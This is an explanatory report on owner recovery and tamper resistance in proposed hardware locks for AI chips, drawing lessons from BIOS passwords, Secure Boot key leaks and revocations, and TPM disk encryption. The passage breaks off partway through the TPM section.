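# Owner Recovery and Tamper Resistance in Hardware Locks for AI Chips

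## Why a lock on an AI chip needs a way back

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security feature in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that verifies or enforces rules about how or where people use the chip. The chips here are the specialized processors in AI data centers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Some proposed mechanisms would only report a broken rule. Others are locks, which would slow or stop the chip for anyone without permission. Any lock made in large numbers will sometimes stop someone who does have permission, and that person needs a way to get the chip running again. Locks are hard to design largely because people without permission can use the same recovery procedure.

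### What the locks are for

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, sort the proposals into four kinds. A chip can count the work it does and sign the total, so that a developer can prove to a regulator how large a training run was. It can check which other chips it is connected to and cap their number, since training a leading model takes many thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. It can answer timed messages from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Or it can run on a license, a signed message that allows one chip a set amount of use. When that amount runs out, the chip slows or stops until its operator obtains another license. Network cards and switches could perform some of these functions, and some versions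 might need only new firmware for existing hardware.

Much of the interest in hardware locks comes from export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. But officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

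In January 2024, the think tank CNAS had published a fuller proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips*, for a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, that license was current. In October 2023, the Commerce Department had asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models and suggested it might exempt chips with such features from some controls. The offer to chip companies is that the government could ban fewer sales if the chips themselves enforced its rules. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before rolling back any controls. Members of Congress have since included location checks in a bill, the Chip Security Act.

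Most of this hardware does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. It classes location checks that use timed messages and ordinary software as near-term. It gives on-chip counters and off-switches a lower grade, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. One estimate it cites is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to carry them. Evidence about what happens to people locked out by mistake therefore has to come from older devices.

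### The false lock and the bypass

Here, the owner is the person or organization that lawfully holds a device and wants to use it, and the authorizer is whoever can allow or refuse its use. A lock can fail in two ways. In a false lock, a fault, a lost credential or a mistaken decision stops the owner from using the device. In a bypass, someone the lock was meant to stop uses the device anyway.

The AI chip proposals leave many ways for false locks to occur. A tamper sensor can trigger when no one has tampered with the chip. Chips in large clusters fail routinely, and if a lock ties a fixed group of chips together, the group won't initially recognize a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the question of how to admit the replacement securely. In a location check, a slow reply to a timed message leaves the chip's position uncertain. A regulator could respond by assuming the worst,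 and would then be unable to distinguish an honest company with a congested network link from a smuggler.

Bypasses are harder to prevent in a lock on an AI chip than in most of computer security, because the attacker may be the customer. Ordinary chip security protects a device's user from outsiders, but this lock has to withstand an owner who has the chip in hand and can spend months attacking it. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

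A recovery path is the procedure for returning a locked device to use. It exists for the victims of false locks, but the people who run it see only requests, and a cheat sends the same request as an honest owner. This ties the two errors together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000,000 chips with locks are in service, and that in a year a recovery desk receives 1,000 honest requests and 50 dishonest ones, each for a single chip. The desk can be lenient or strict in judging these requests.

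| Invented example, per year | Lenient desk | Strict desk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of honest requests approved | 99% | 90% |
| Owners who stay locked out | 10 | 100 |
| Share of dishonest requests approved | 10% | 1% |
| Cheats who get through | 5 | 0.5 on average |

Moving from the lenient desk to the strict one stops 4.5 more cheats a year but locks out 90 more owners, or 20 for every cheat stopped. If one bypass does harm *B* and one false lock does harm *F*, the strict desk is better only when *B* is more than 20 times *F*. Closing the desk would stop all 50 cheats, at least by this route, but lock out all 1,000 owners.

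Whether *B* passes that mark depends on what the requests are for. A single smuggled chip adds little to a training run that needs thousands, but a request could also cover a shipment of 2,400, which would add much more. False locks also add up in large clusters. At one honest request per thousand chips a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a false lock about twice a week. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers train on clusters larger than that, and that a rate of false alerts that is tiny for one chip can still disrupt a large cluster.

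The example makes the lenient desk look better than it would be, because it holds the number of dishonest requests at 50. More cheats would apply once they learned that the desk was lenient. Besides choosing how strict the desk is, a designer can reduce both errors at once if the desk can require something that honest owners already have and cheats cannot obtain.

The figure of five successful cheats also holds only if each approval unlocks only one chip. If the desk approves requests by signing them with a secret key, a thief who copies the key can approve unlocking all 1,000,000 chips.

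### How a chip decides what to run

That last danger comes from how modern devices establish what to trust. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware, and it remains stored when the power is off. Everything else runs on top of the firmware, so an attacker who replaces it controls the device and can usually switch off any lock it enforces.

Makers guard against this with digital signatures. The maker keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key in every device. It signs each update with the private key, and the device checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one bit of the update has changed since signing. The device can therefore confirm that the update came from its maker and that nobody altered it on the way.

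The component that checks a chip's license must itself be verified by something else. This chain of verification ends in a root of trust, the small part of a device whose correct behavior all its other security checks depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Current AI chips already have one. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the chip itself, a key fused into each GPU to establish its identity, and a start-up process that loads only firmware signed by Nvidia. Nvidia built these features to protect customers' data, but a license check would depend on much the same parts.

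Old firmware with a known security hole still carries a genuine signature, so an attacker can reinstall it to bring the hole back. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up, and the device will not run firmware whose version number is below the counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, written for the company's small Jetson computers, describes keeping the number in fuses, which are bits on the chip that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. An owner whose device fails after a bad update would normally recover by reinstalling the version that worked, but rollback protection may permanently prevent that.

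Attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running, extends the same idea to remote parties. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the device supplies evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and the party deciding whether to trust the device relies on the result. A device that reports truthfully can still fail the appraisal if the policy is out of date. A dishonest owner who reads the device's private key can have a different machine sign in its place, which is why O'Gara and colleagues treat keys that the owner cannot read as a condition for any location check.

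### Three things called recovery

The main US standard on firmware security is Special Publication 800-193, which NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* announced in May 2018. It is based on three principles. Protection prevents unauthorized changes to firmware and important settings, detection identifies changes that happen anyway, and recovery restores the firmware and settings to a sound state. The standard addresses the concern that an attack on firmware could leave a machine permanently unusable or in need of reprogramming at the factory.

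*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of the standard (Regenscheid, 2017), uses "recovery" narrowly to mean restoring firmware code and "critical data", roughly the settings a device needs to start and run securely. This gets the hardware working again, but recovering the owner's files is a separate matter. A support desk can reset a laptop with an encrypted disk to working order, but the owner will still lose the files on it unless somebody kept a copy of the key. Keeping such a copy with a third party is called key escrow, and it creates another copy of the key that could be stolen.

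Restoring trust after a breach is a separate kind of recovery. If a thief takes a maker's signing key, every device may keep running normally, but nobody can tell genuine firmware from the thief's. Regenscheid asks makers to plan for this with a hierarchy of keys or simply a way to replace the public key stored in the device. One kind of recovery can also hinder another. Overwriting corrupted firmware gets a machine running but may destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. If the backup copy is the same version that the attacker broke, the machine cycles between attack and recovery.

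The draft also divides control over updates between the maker and the owner. The maker typically authenticates an update by confirming that it is genuine, and the owner authorizes it by deciding whether to install it. When remote methods fail, the draft allows a person at the machine to approve a repair, for instance with a dedicated button, because malware cannot press a button. Regenscheid warns that this leaves the machine open to a rogue administrator and suits only places with strong physical security. That makes it unsuitable for a chip in a smuggler's warehouse, where the person at the button is the one the lock is meant to stop. A license or location lock also moves the power to authorize from the owner to someone else, and the standard's recovery methods, designed for faults and outside attackers, do not resolve a dispute over who has permission.

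### Who, on what evidence, how reversibly, how widely

How a lock will fail is largely predictable from who can unlock it, what evidence unlocking requires, whether the lock is reversible, and how many devices one failure exposes.

The power to unlock a chip may lie with the owner alone, the maker's support staff, a regulator, or several states that must agree. Under the CNAS proposal, either the manufacturer or a regulator renews licenses. CNAS maintains that this requires no backdoor, meaning a way into or around a device's protection that its owner has not been told of or cannot refuse. Its later working paper gives the Clipper chip as the example to avoid. The US National Security Agency presented the chip as a security improvement, but it contained a built-in way for government officials to reach private data. A recovery path that owners do not know about would also be a backdoor, however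 good the reasons for building it.

A password shows that someone knows it, pressing a button shows that someone is in the room, and attestation shows what software a chip is running. None of these proves lawful possession. Even an invoice may not help much, since the shell company in Malaysia bought its chips from a reseller and could presumably have produced a genuine one.

An expired license can be replaced, so the owner loses only some time, but a blown fuse is permanent. Ansari describes designs in which a sealed enclosure would permanently disable the chip if it detected an intrusion, so the owner would lose the chip to a false alarm.

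Only one device is at risk if each has its own password, but every chip a company has ever sold is at risk if they all accept the same signing key. False locks can affect just as many chips. If a single authorizer issues every license and its servers fail, or the company running them closes, each honest owner's chip stops when its current license runs out.

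## Firmware passwords on personal computers

Business laptops have had firmware locks for decades, and their makers differ in how they help an owner who forgets the password. Dell issues a code that opens the lock. Lenovo and HP require the owner to pay for a new main circuit board. Apple asks owners of its older Macs to come in person with a receipt.

The firmware that starts a PC is called the BIOS. A newer standard, UEFI, has largely replaced the original design, but PC makers still call both BIOS.

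### What the password protects

A white paper by Lenovo (2015) on one of its ThinkPad laptops describes two BIOS passwords. The power-on password lets a person start the machine. The supervisor password lets an administrator change protected settings, such as which disk the machine starts from and whether users may install new firmware. If the administrator sets only the supervisor password, the laptop starts without requiring a password, so an owner who has forgotten the supervisor password may not notice until they try to change a setting or sell the machine.

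A tamper sensor can make a lost password much worse. Some ThinkPads can be set to detect when someone removes the bottom cover, after which the laptop will not finish starting until someone enters the supervisor password. An owner who has lost that password could therefore make a working laptop unusable just by opening it for a repair.

Firmware settings need protection because other defenses depend on them. In an April 2020 white paper, HP gave the example of an attacker at the machine who could turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software a PC starts with, and then install malware that the operating system cannot detect. Apple's *Firmware password protection in an Intel-based Mac* describes a similar password that stops people from starting the computer from an unauthorized disk or in its recovery mode. Macs with Apple's own processors don't need it, because their recovery system asks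 for a user's login when disk encryption is on.

None of these passwords encrypts the owner's files, so a thief can move an unprotected disk to another computer and read it there. A disk can have its own password, but the disk checks that password, so the laptop maker may be unable to help an owner who forgets it.

Early PCs kept their BIOS settings in a small memory that needed a battery to hold its contents, so removing the battery erased the settings, often including the password. Many newer machines use memory that keeps its contents without power. HP says its business computers have a separate security controller that holds settings and user credentials in cryptographically protected storage. Removing the battery does not clear that storage, and replacing the disk does not remove the password, because it isn't stored on the disk. However, Dell still lists some machines on which disconnecting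 the battery clears the BIOS passwords.

### Codes, new boards and receipts

According to Dell's *How to Reset, Remove, or Recover BIOS Passwords*, a locked computer displays a code, which the owner gives to Dell's support staff along with proof of ownership. The staff reply with a release code that unlocks the machine. Most Dell desktops also have a hardware reset inside the case that clears the passwords without proof of ownership. Dell laptops do not, which is probably wise because people carry laptops around and lose them.

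Lenovo offers no such code. According to Lenovo's *ThinkPad X9-14 Gen 1 User Guide*, no service procedure removes a lost supervisor password, but an authorized service provider can replace the system board for a fee. Lenovo's *Administrator password*, a page from a server manual, gives the same remedy. HP used to supply a file that cleared the password on some business laptops, but stopped in March 2019. HP now says it cannot reset a forgotten BIOS password on its business PCs and that the customer must pay for a new system board.

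Replacing the board has a large advantage for the maker because nobody has to judge who the owner is. A thief and an honest owner face the same bill, and there is no code or key to steal. However, owners bear the whole cost of false locks. The policy would also be harsher for AI chips than for laptops, because a laptop's board is only one of several parts, but if the lock is inside the processor, the owner has to buy another processor.

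Apple's procedure for older Macs depends on proof of purchase. In *Forgot EFI (Firmware) password, but I’m the owner and have Apple ID*, Ibrahim (2025) asked for help with a locked 2017 MacBook Pro and could sign in to the Apple account linked to it. The reply quoted Apple's instructions to make an in-person appointment and bring the original receipt or invoice. In *forgotten my MacBook Pro firmware password* (2020), the owner of a laptop bought in 2011 reported that a service center had refused to reset it without the receipt, which the owner no longer had. A receipt is reasonable evidence of ownership in the first year or two, but it gets harder to produce as the machine ages, and a determined thief could forge one.

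Some later Intel Macs allow recovery without proof of purchase. According to a reply to An Ominous (2023), *What exact documentation is needed for MacBook firmware reset?*, the owner of a 2018 model could clear the password by restoring the firmware of its security chip, which also erases everything on the Mac. A thief who does this can't get the files, but the firmware password no longer prevents the thief from using the computer.

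Dell cannot create release codes for passwords on NVMe drives, the fast solid-state disks in most current laptops. According to Lenovo's guide, there is no way to reset a forgotten NVMe password or recover the data. The owner can buy a new drive but loses the data on the old one.

### When the calculation became public

Dell's support desk asks for proof of ownership before giving out the code that unlocks a laptop. The laptop itself checks only the code, so anyone who can work it out can unlock the laptop without proving ownership.

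Dell's *DSA-2020-119*, a security advisory first issued in December 2020, acknowledged that unauthorized tools could do this. The recovery password was computed from the code on the screen, using a fixed calculation shared by whole product lines. Once the calculation was public, it worked for every machine in those lines, however strong the owner's password. Dell says most of its commercial computers and some consumer models are affected.

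Dell rated the severity as medium, 5.1 out of 10, mainly because an attacker needs physical access to the machine. The recovery password opens the BIOS settings, including the one that turns off Secure Boot. It can also unlock a disk that relies on a BIOS-managed password, though owners can choose in advance to have the disk erase itself if anyone uses the recovery password on it. The password does not bypass the operating system's login or decrypt files. An attacker also can't use it to install forged firmware, because the computer still checks the maker's signature.

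Using the recovery password also removes the owner's passwords, so the attack is tamper-evident. This helps an owner who returns to a laptop left in a hotel room, but not one whose laptop is gone.

The advisory's main remedy is an option that turns off Dell's recovery passwords on a given machine. Most commercial models have had the option since 2011, but those with firmware from the supplier Insyde got it only in releases from March 2024 onward, more than three years after the advisory. Dell warns that an owner who turns on the option and then forgets the password will have to replace the motherboard or the disk. In effect, each Dell customer can choose between Dell's policy and Lenovo's. This seems sensible, since a company knows better than Dell whether it is more likely to suffer a targeted theft or to lose its passwords.

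Sharing one recovery secret across a product line also makes an attack more worthwhile. Suppose discovering the secret costs $100,000. If it opens a million laptops, the cost is ten cents per laptop, and other people can copy the secret for free. If it opens only one company's 5,000 laptops, the cost is $20 per laptop. If it opens a single laptop, the attack is rarely worth the cost.

Even if each machine has its own recovery secret, so that a stolen secret unlocks only one laptop, a maker that keeps all the secrets in one database risks having them all stolen at once. The maker can avoid this by keeping no copies, but then it can't help an owner who loses the only copy.

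### Signed commands in place of passwords

HP's newer system, Sure Admin, stores the secret with the owner instead of in the computer. HP's 2020 white paper lists problems with passwords, including that organizations forget them and reuse them on many machines. It also notes that an administrator has to reveal the password every time it is used, even to change a minor setting.

HP's Sure Admin uses the same kind of signature that protects firmware updates, except that the owner holds the private key and signs each command with it. Each command carries a number that must be higher than the last one the computer accepted, so an eavesdropper cannot record a command and resend it. HP offers Sure Admin on most of its business PCs made since 2018. It is optional, and turning it on disables the BIOS password.

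The owner creates three pairs of keys. The table draws on HP's setup guide and on HP's account of the underlying platform.

| Private key | What it allows | If the owner loses only this key |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key | Installing or replacing the signing key, and removing the system by signed command | The owner can still remove the system from the BIOS menu |
| Signing key | Changing settings and updating firmware | The owner can use the endorsement key to install a new signing key |
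| Local access key | Opening the BIOS menu at the machine | The owner can use the signing key to install a new local access key |

An owner can therefore recover from losing any one of the three, but not from losing all of them at once, which could easily happen to a company that keeps them in the same folder. The PC would keep running, but nobody could change its protected settings. Firmware updates also need a signature, so the owner could no longer use them to install security fixes.

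To open the BIOS menu in person, a technician scans a code on the screen with a phone app, which returns a PIN that works once. This resembles Dell's exchange of codes, but producing the PIN requires the owner's private key, so publishing the calculation would not let strangers in. HP recommends keeping that key on a server that the app contacts, because a key stored on a technician's phone can be lost with the phone.

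Lenovo now has its own certificate system. According to the *ThinkPad X9-15 Gen 1 User Guide*, the owner's IT department issues the unlock code, which works for at most two hours and expires sooner if the computer restarts. For companies that use the system, a certificate replaces the supervisor password, which Lenovo still cannot remove if it is forgotten.

HP's instructions for large deployments use the same three keys on every computer, so a fleet usually shares one set of keys. A thief who steals them can control that organization's computers but not anyone else's. An organization could limit the damage further by using separate keys for each computer, but it would then have thousands more keys to manage.

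Microsoft's equivalent for its Surface computers leaves less room for error. *Get started with Surface Enterprise Management Mode (SEMM)* warns that if an organization loses the certificate it used to enroll a device, or the certificate becomes corrupt, nobody can remove or reset the management lock. A reset also requires that the certificate has not expired, and Microsoft recommends certificates that last 15 months and do not renew automatically. The computer keeps working after the certificate expires, so an organization that keeps its laptops for four years could discover the lapse only when it tries to sell them.

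An administrator who neglects a Surface's certificate loses control of the settings, but the computer still works, so there is time to fix the problem. An expired license on an AI chip would leave much less time.

### Used computers nobody can unlock

All these recovery paths assume that the person asking set the lock, or at least bought the machine new. A second-hand buyer usually has neither the password nor the original receipt, and has no access to a former owner's keys.

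Companies that refurbish office computers receive many locked machines. Resource Recycling (2021), a trade publication, reported that they have to set these machines aside while they ask the former owner or the software provider to release them. If a locked laptop reaches a buyer, the buyer may complain to the company that used to own it, which may then suspect the refurbisher of theft. Aaron Mills, refurbishment manager at 3R Technology in Washington State, estimated to Resource Recycling that the firm could not unlock 5% to 10% of the locked units it received. Most of its customers were diligent about unlocking machines, and one took locked computers back to do so. Refurbishers with less helpful customers probably fail to unlock a larger share. Some customers of another firm, Dynamic Lifecycle Innovations, told it to scrap the locked machines.

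A former owner's cooperation is not always enough to unlock a computer, either. HeyHey16K (2025) wrote on Microsoft's community site that their organization had removed retired Surface laptops from its management system, but its recycling company still could not clear the firmware controls with a procedure that had worked for years. A Microsoft employee suggested contacting support.

In *Dell Vostro 3550 i7* (2023), a thread on Dell's forum, a British charity asked about several donated laptops with locked firmware. The business that donated them had refused to help further, and the charity thought it had already spent more on the laptops than they were worth. Another forum member replied that without the donor's password they were best recycled. Dell does have a procedure for unlocking such laptops, at least on paper. In *unlock the BIOS of my laptop*, Kyando (2025) asked about an old Dell,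 and a company representative said that support was limited because the warranty had ended more than five years earlier. Dell could still provide a code if Kyando proved ownership or completed a formal ownership transfer, but a transfer may be difficult when the previous owner has stopped answering.

Resale prices reflect the risk. Cesar, in *What if my laptop is locked with a BIOS password?*, tells people selling to the buyback company Gadget Salvation to list a locked laptop as having a defective motherboard. That is about right, since the official remedy at Lenovo and HP is a new motherboard. The company that set the password benefited from the lock while it used the laptop. Once it has given the laptop away, it loses nothing if the laptop is scrapped, so it has little reason to spend an afternoon looking for the password.

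## Secure Boot: signing keys that leak, are revoked or expire

Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012, checks the software that runs before the operating system, where malware is hardest to detect. A BIOS password locks one PC, or at most one organization's PCs, but nearly every Windows PC depends on the same few Secure Boot signing keys. Microsoft and the PC makers sometimes have to withdraw trust from software they once approved. Several times since 2016, they have done so too late or have stopped honest owners' computers from starting.

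### How a PC decides what may start

When a PC starts, its firmware runs first. Before starting any other program, such as the operating system's boot loader, the firmware checks it against a list of revoked software and a list of allowed programs and signers. It refuses to run anything on the revoked list. It runs other programs only if the allowed list includes the exact program or a certificate that the program's signature leads back to. A certificate is a public key with its holder's name and an expiry date. The Windows boot loader then checks the next part of Windows in a similar way.

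Microsoft (2025) describes the hierarchy of keys that controls changes to these lists.

| Stored in the firmware | Who usually controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | The PC maker | Authorizes changes to the key-exchange keys |
| Key-exchange keys | Microsoft, sometimes also the maker | Authorize changes to the two lists |
| Allowed list | Microsoft and the maker | Identifies the signers and programs that the PC accepts |
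| Revoked list | Microsoft | Identifies the signers and programs that the PC refuses |

Linux usually needs Microsoft's signature to start on these PCs too. Microsoft signs a small program called shim, which contains a Linux distributor's key and uses it to check the rest of the system.

On most PCs, an owner can take control of the whole key hierarchy. Someone at the machine deletes the maker's platform key in the firmware menu, after which the PC accepts new keys without a signature. The owner then enrolls the public half of their own platform key and keeps the private half. The private half can later authorize new key-exchange keys or a change of ownership, according to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. If the owner also removes Microsoft's certificates, the PC may refuse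 the firmware on its own graphics card, because Microsoft signed it. The menu usually has an option to restore the factory keys. Linux users can avoid some of this work by adding a key to shim's own list and confirming the change at the keyboard.

A thief who has the machine could enroll keys too, unless a BIOS password protects the menu. Most PCs also let the person at the keyboard turn Secure Boot off, which has let many owners recover from false locks.

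### A policy file that relaxed the rules

The Windows boot loader reads signed policy files that specify which checks to make. Microsoft signed a policy that relaxed the signature check so that its developers could test unfinished versions of Windows that lacked the normal signatures. The policy was an add-on to a stricter one, and it came with conditions. Newer boot loaders applied the conditions, but older ones ignored them and accepted the file as a complete policy. Microsoft then left the file on devices it sold to the public.

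In August 2016, two researchers calling themselves MY123 and Slipstream published an account of the mistake. The press called the file a "golden key", although no private key had leaked. Someone with administrator rights could use the file to make a device run software that Microsoft had not approved. This mattered most on Windows tablets with Arm processors, because Microsoft's rules prevented their owners from turning Secure Boot off. The bypass was also the only way for those owners to install another operating system.

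Microsoft revoked the policy in July 2016 and some of the older boot loaders in August. The researchers argued that Microsoft could not in practice revoke all the older boot loaders, because they were also on installation discs, recovery partitions and backups. Revoking them would have disabled the tools that owners need when a PC fails. An authorizer that signs a new kind of permission therefore has to consider how every older program it still trusts will interpret that permission.

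### Test keys on hundreds of models

The maker's platform key is at the top of the hierarchy, so anyone who has its private half can authorize a new key-exchange key, then a new signer, and have the PC accept malware as approved software. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included a test platform key in its samples. The certificate was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and makers were supposed to replace the key with their own, but many did not.

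The private half of one test key leaked. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) says the leak went largely unnoticed until January 2023, when researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found it. Binarly published its findings in July 2024 under the name PKfail. TechSpot reported that the leaked key affected more than 200 PC models. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gave a total of 813 products, including those with other test keys, whose private halves had not necessarily leaked.

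Binarly also set up a free service for checking firmware. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported that 791 of the 10,095 firmware files people submitted, about 8%, contained an untrusted key. They included firmware from cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. People chose what to submit, so this is a poor estimate for PCs in general, but Binarly's own collection gave a similar figure of around 10%.

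CERT/CC found that nothing in the firmware rejected a key because of its label. AMI told CERT/CC that it provides the test keys for development, not production. Phoenix, another firmware supplier, said that every independent supplier has had a customer who failed to replace a test key. The mistake was easy to make because a PC with a test key starts normally and passes its own checks.

Microsoft cannot fix a bad platform key by adding it to the revoked list, because that list only covers the software a PC may start, so the key has to be replaced. Supermicro issued corrected firmware, but Intel said its affected products were no longer supported. Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the test keys, and an owner can also enroll a new platform key from the firmware menu. The owner's control over the keys made the PC safer in this case, because the owner could replace a bad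 key even when the maker no longer provided a fix.

Keys in fuses are much harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware itself, using a key whose fingerprint the maker has fused into the hardware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a 2023 ransomware attack on the PC maker MSI that exposed four private Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 devices. Firmware released in 2025 still used leaked Boot Guard keys, but Binarly had found no newly released devices with PKfail that year, because makers could put a proper platform key in new firmware. If an AI chip's root of trust depended on a single fused key, a leak could force its maker to choose between tolerating bypasses and replacing the chips.

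Makers also differ in how widely they reuse each platform key. Matrosov and Pagani found 6 different keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's, so one leaked key would probably expose a larger share of Acer's machines than of Lenovo's.

### Revocations that stopped honest owners

In July 2020, the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. A mistake in how GRUB read its settings file could let an attacker with administrator rights run code before the operating system started. PCs that had never run Linux were also at risk, because most of them trusted Microsoft's signature on shim, a small program that loads GRUB, and an attacker could install a vulnerable copy of GRUB.

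Fixing this meant installing a new boot loader and then revoking the old one. Any machine still using the old one when it was revoked would not start. Updates from Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, left some Red Hat and CentOS machines unable to start, and the company told customers not to install them until it issued corrected versions a few days later. The replacement software caused these false locks before any revocation had taken effect. But an authorizer that revokes the old version in a hurry pressures everyone else to install a replacement with little testing.

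According to the shim project's documentation, revoking the software affected by BootHole took 3 certificates and 150 fingerprints of individual programs. These filled about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically reserves for revocations, so three or four such incidents would use up that space. The shim developers and Microsoft responded with SBAT, a form of rollback protection for boot programs. Raising the minimum version number by one blocks every older version at once, which saves space but also affects every owner who still uses one.

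Microsoft raised the minimum in its August 2024 Windows update to block old versions of shim. It said the change would not apply to PCs with both Windows and Linux installed, though it warned that older Linux installation discs might stop working. However, heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux* reports that Windows often failed to detect the second system. When owners of those PCs tried to start Linux, they got a message that "something has gone seriously wrong." Thurrott's *Microsoft’s August Security Updates May Prevent Linux to Boot on Dual-Boot Devices* lists the affected versions, from Windows 10 22H2 to the latest Windows 11, and Windows Server 2012 and newer.

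Neowin reported that Microsoft's instructions told affected owners to start by turning Secure Boot off. Microsoft dropped the change from its September updates but did not announce a full fix until May 2025. It had tried to spare lawful users but failed because it could not reliably identify them. A regulator revoking the licenses of a smuggler's AI chips would need better information about who held each chip than Microsoft had about what was on each disk.

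Revocations can also arrive too late. Matrosov and Pagani compared Microsoft's revocation list with the one on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard. The Forum's list lacked some entries, so PCs from any maker that relied on it remained vulnerable to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

### What an expired certificate stops

Expiry also withdraws trust, and is in principle easier to manage because the date is known years in advance. The 2011 certificate that authorizes changes to the two lists expired on June 24, 2026, the one for other companies' boot software on June 27, and the one for the Windows boot loader on October 19. Microsoft (2026) described replacing the certificates as routine maintenance that keeps old keys from becoming a weak point.

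*Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in October that all the 2011 certificates had expired and that PCs without the new ones still started. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), these PCs still get ordinary Windows updates but can no longer receive new revocations or fixes for the software that runs before Windows. The owner's computer therefore keeps working but gradually becomes less secure, whereas an AI chip with an expired license would slow or stop.

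Letting PCs accept signed software after the signing certificate expires also helps attackers. In 2026, ESET, a security company, described 11 old versions of shim that could still bypass Secure Boot. CERT/CC explains that some companies had made their own versions and never updated them when others found flaws in the original. The expiry of the certificate behind their signatures made no difference, because a PC accepts old signed software until someone revokes it (The Hacker News, 2026). ESET reported the 11 versions in February, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9.

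More of these forgotten bootloaders may exist. According to HotHardware's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*, nobody kept a central record of the versions signed before 2017, and Microsoft cannot revoke a program it has not identified. Binarly estimated in September 2025 that a modern PC typically trusts about 1,500 signed programs. An authorizer for AI chips could avoid this problem fairly easily by recording everything it signs from the start.

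### Replacing the certificates

Most home users did not have to do anything, as Microsoft (2025) had promised, because the new certificates came with regular Windows updates. Organizations that manage their own PCs had to arrange the change themselves, and some machines first needed new firmware from their maker. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025), only supported versions of Windows receive the certificates, and PCs with Secure Boot turned off do not get them. An owner who missed the date can still install them.

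According to a Microsoft troubleshooting guide (2026), Windows first adds the new certificates to the allowed list, then updates the key-exchange key, and only then installs a boot loader that depends on a new certificate. If a step fails, Windows stops there and tries again later. The old boot loader keeps working in the meantime, so a failed update should not lock anyone out.

This plan failed on some machines because faulty firmware overwrote the old certificates instead of adding the new ones to the allowed list. The PC then would not run its existing boot loader. Other PCs updated successfully but stopped starting when somebody reset the firmware to its factory settings, a common first response to a computer problem. The reset removed the new certificate, which the new boot loader already on the disk needed. Microsoft provides a recovery program that restores the missing certificate,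 but the owner needs a second PC to prepare it.

Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) reported that a spring firmware update froze some expensive HP workstations at the HP logo, while other HP machines repeatedly prompted for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Windows Report's *HP Confirms BIOS Update Bug Causing BitLocker Recovery Loops* says that some returned to the same screen even after the owner entered the correct key. HP later published corrected firmware. In *BitLocker Loop / Soft-Brick After Secure Boot 2023 Certificate Update*, kasual (2026) described a similar loop on an Asus laptop after the June update. These reports don't show how common the failures were, and Microsoft says the vast majority of PCs update automatically.

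By late June, Microsoft had paused the change on some models with known faults. Microsoft (2026) says it blocked others entirely because their hardware or firmware could not support the automatic update. In July, Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) described an administrator whose Dell fleet had mostly updated, except for one desktop model. Dell did not answer the administrator's question during Microsoft's online session.

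Some PCs may never get the new key-exchange key. Installing it requires a signature from the maker's platform key, and according to Microsoft's guide, owners have no supported way to install it manually without that signature. This requirement prevents Microsoft, or a thief with Microsoft's keys, from taking over a PC without its maker's consent. But makers stop supporting old models, and some go out of business. PCs left without the new key will still start, but nobody will be able to update their list of revoked software through Windows.

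## TPMs and recovery keys for encrypted disks

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in nearly all current PCs. It records what runs while the PC starts but, unlike Secure Boot, does not block unapproved software. If the record differs from the expected one, the TPM withholds the key to the encrypted disk. The owner then needs a recovery key, and many owners do not know they have one.

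### How a TPM releases a disk key

A TPM can be a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, a TPM can create key pairs whose private keys never leave the TPM, so malware that controls Windows cannot copy them.

As the PC starts, each program computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. It sends this measurement to the TPM before running the next program. The TPM keeps the results in a small set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only add a measurement, and the TPM then computes:

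new value = hash(old value followed by the measurement)

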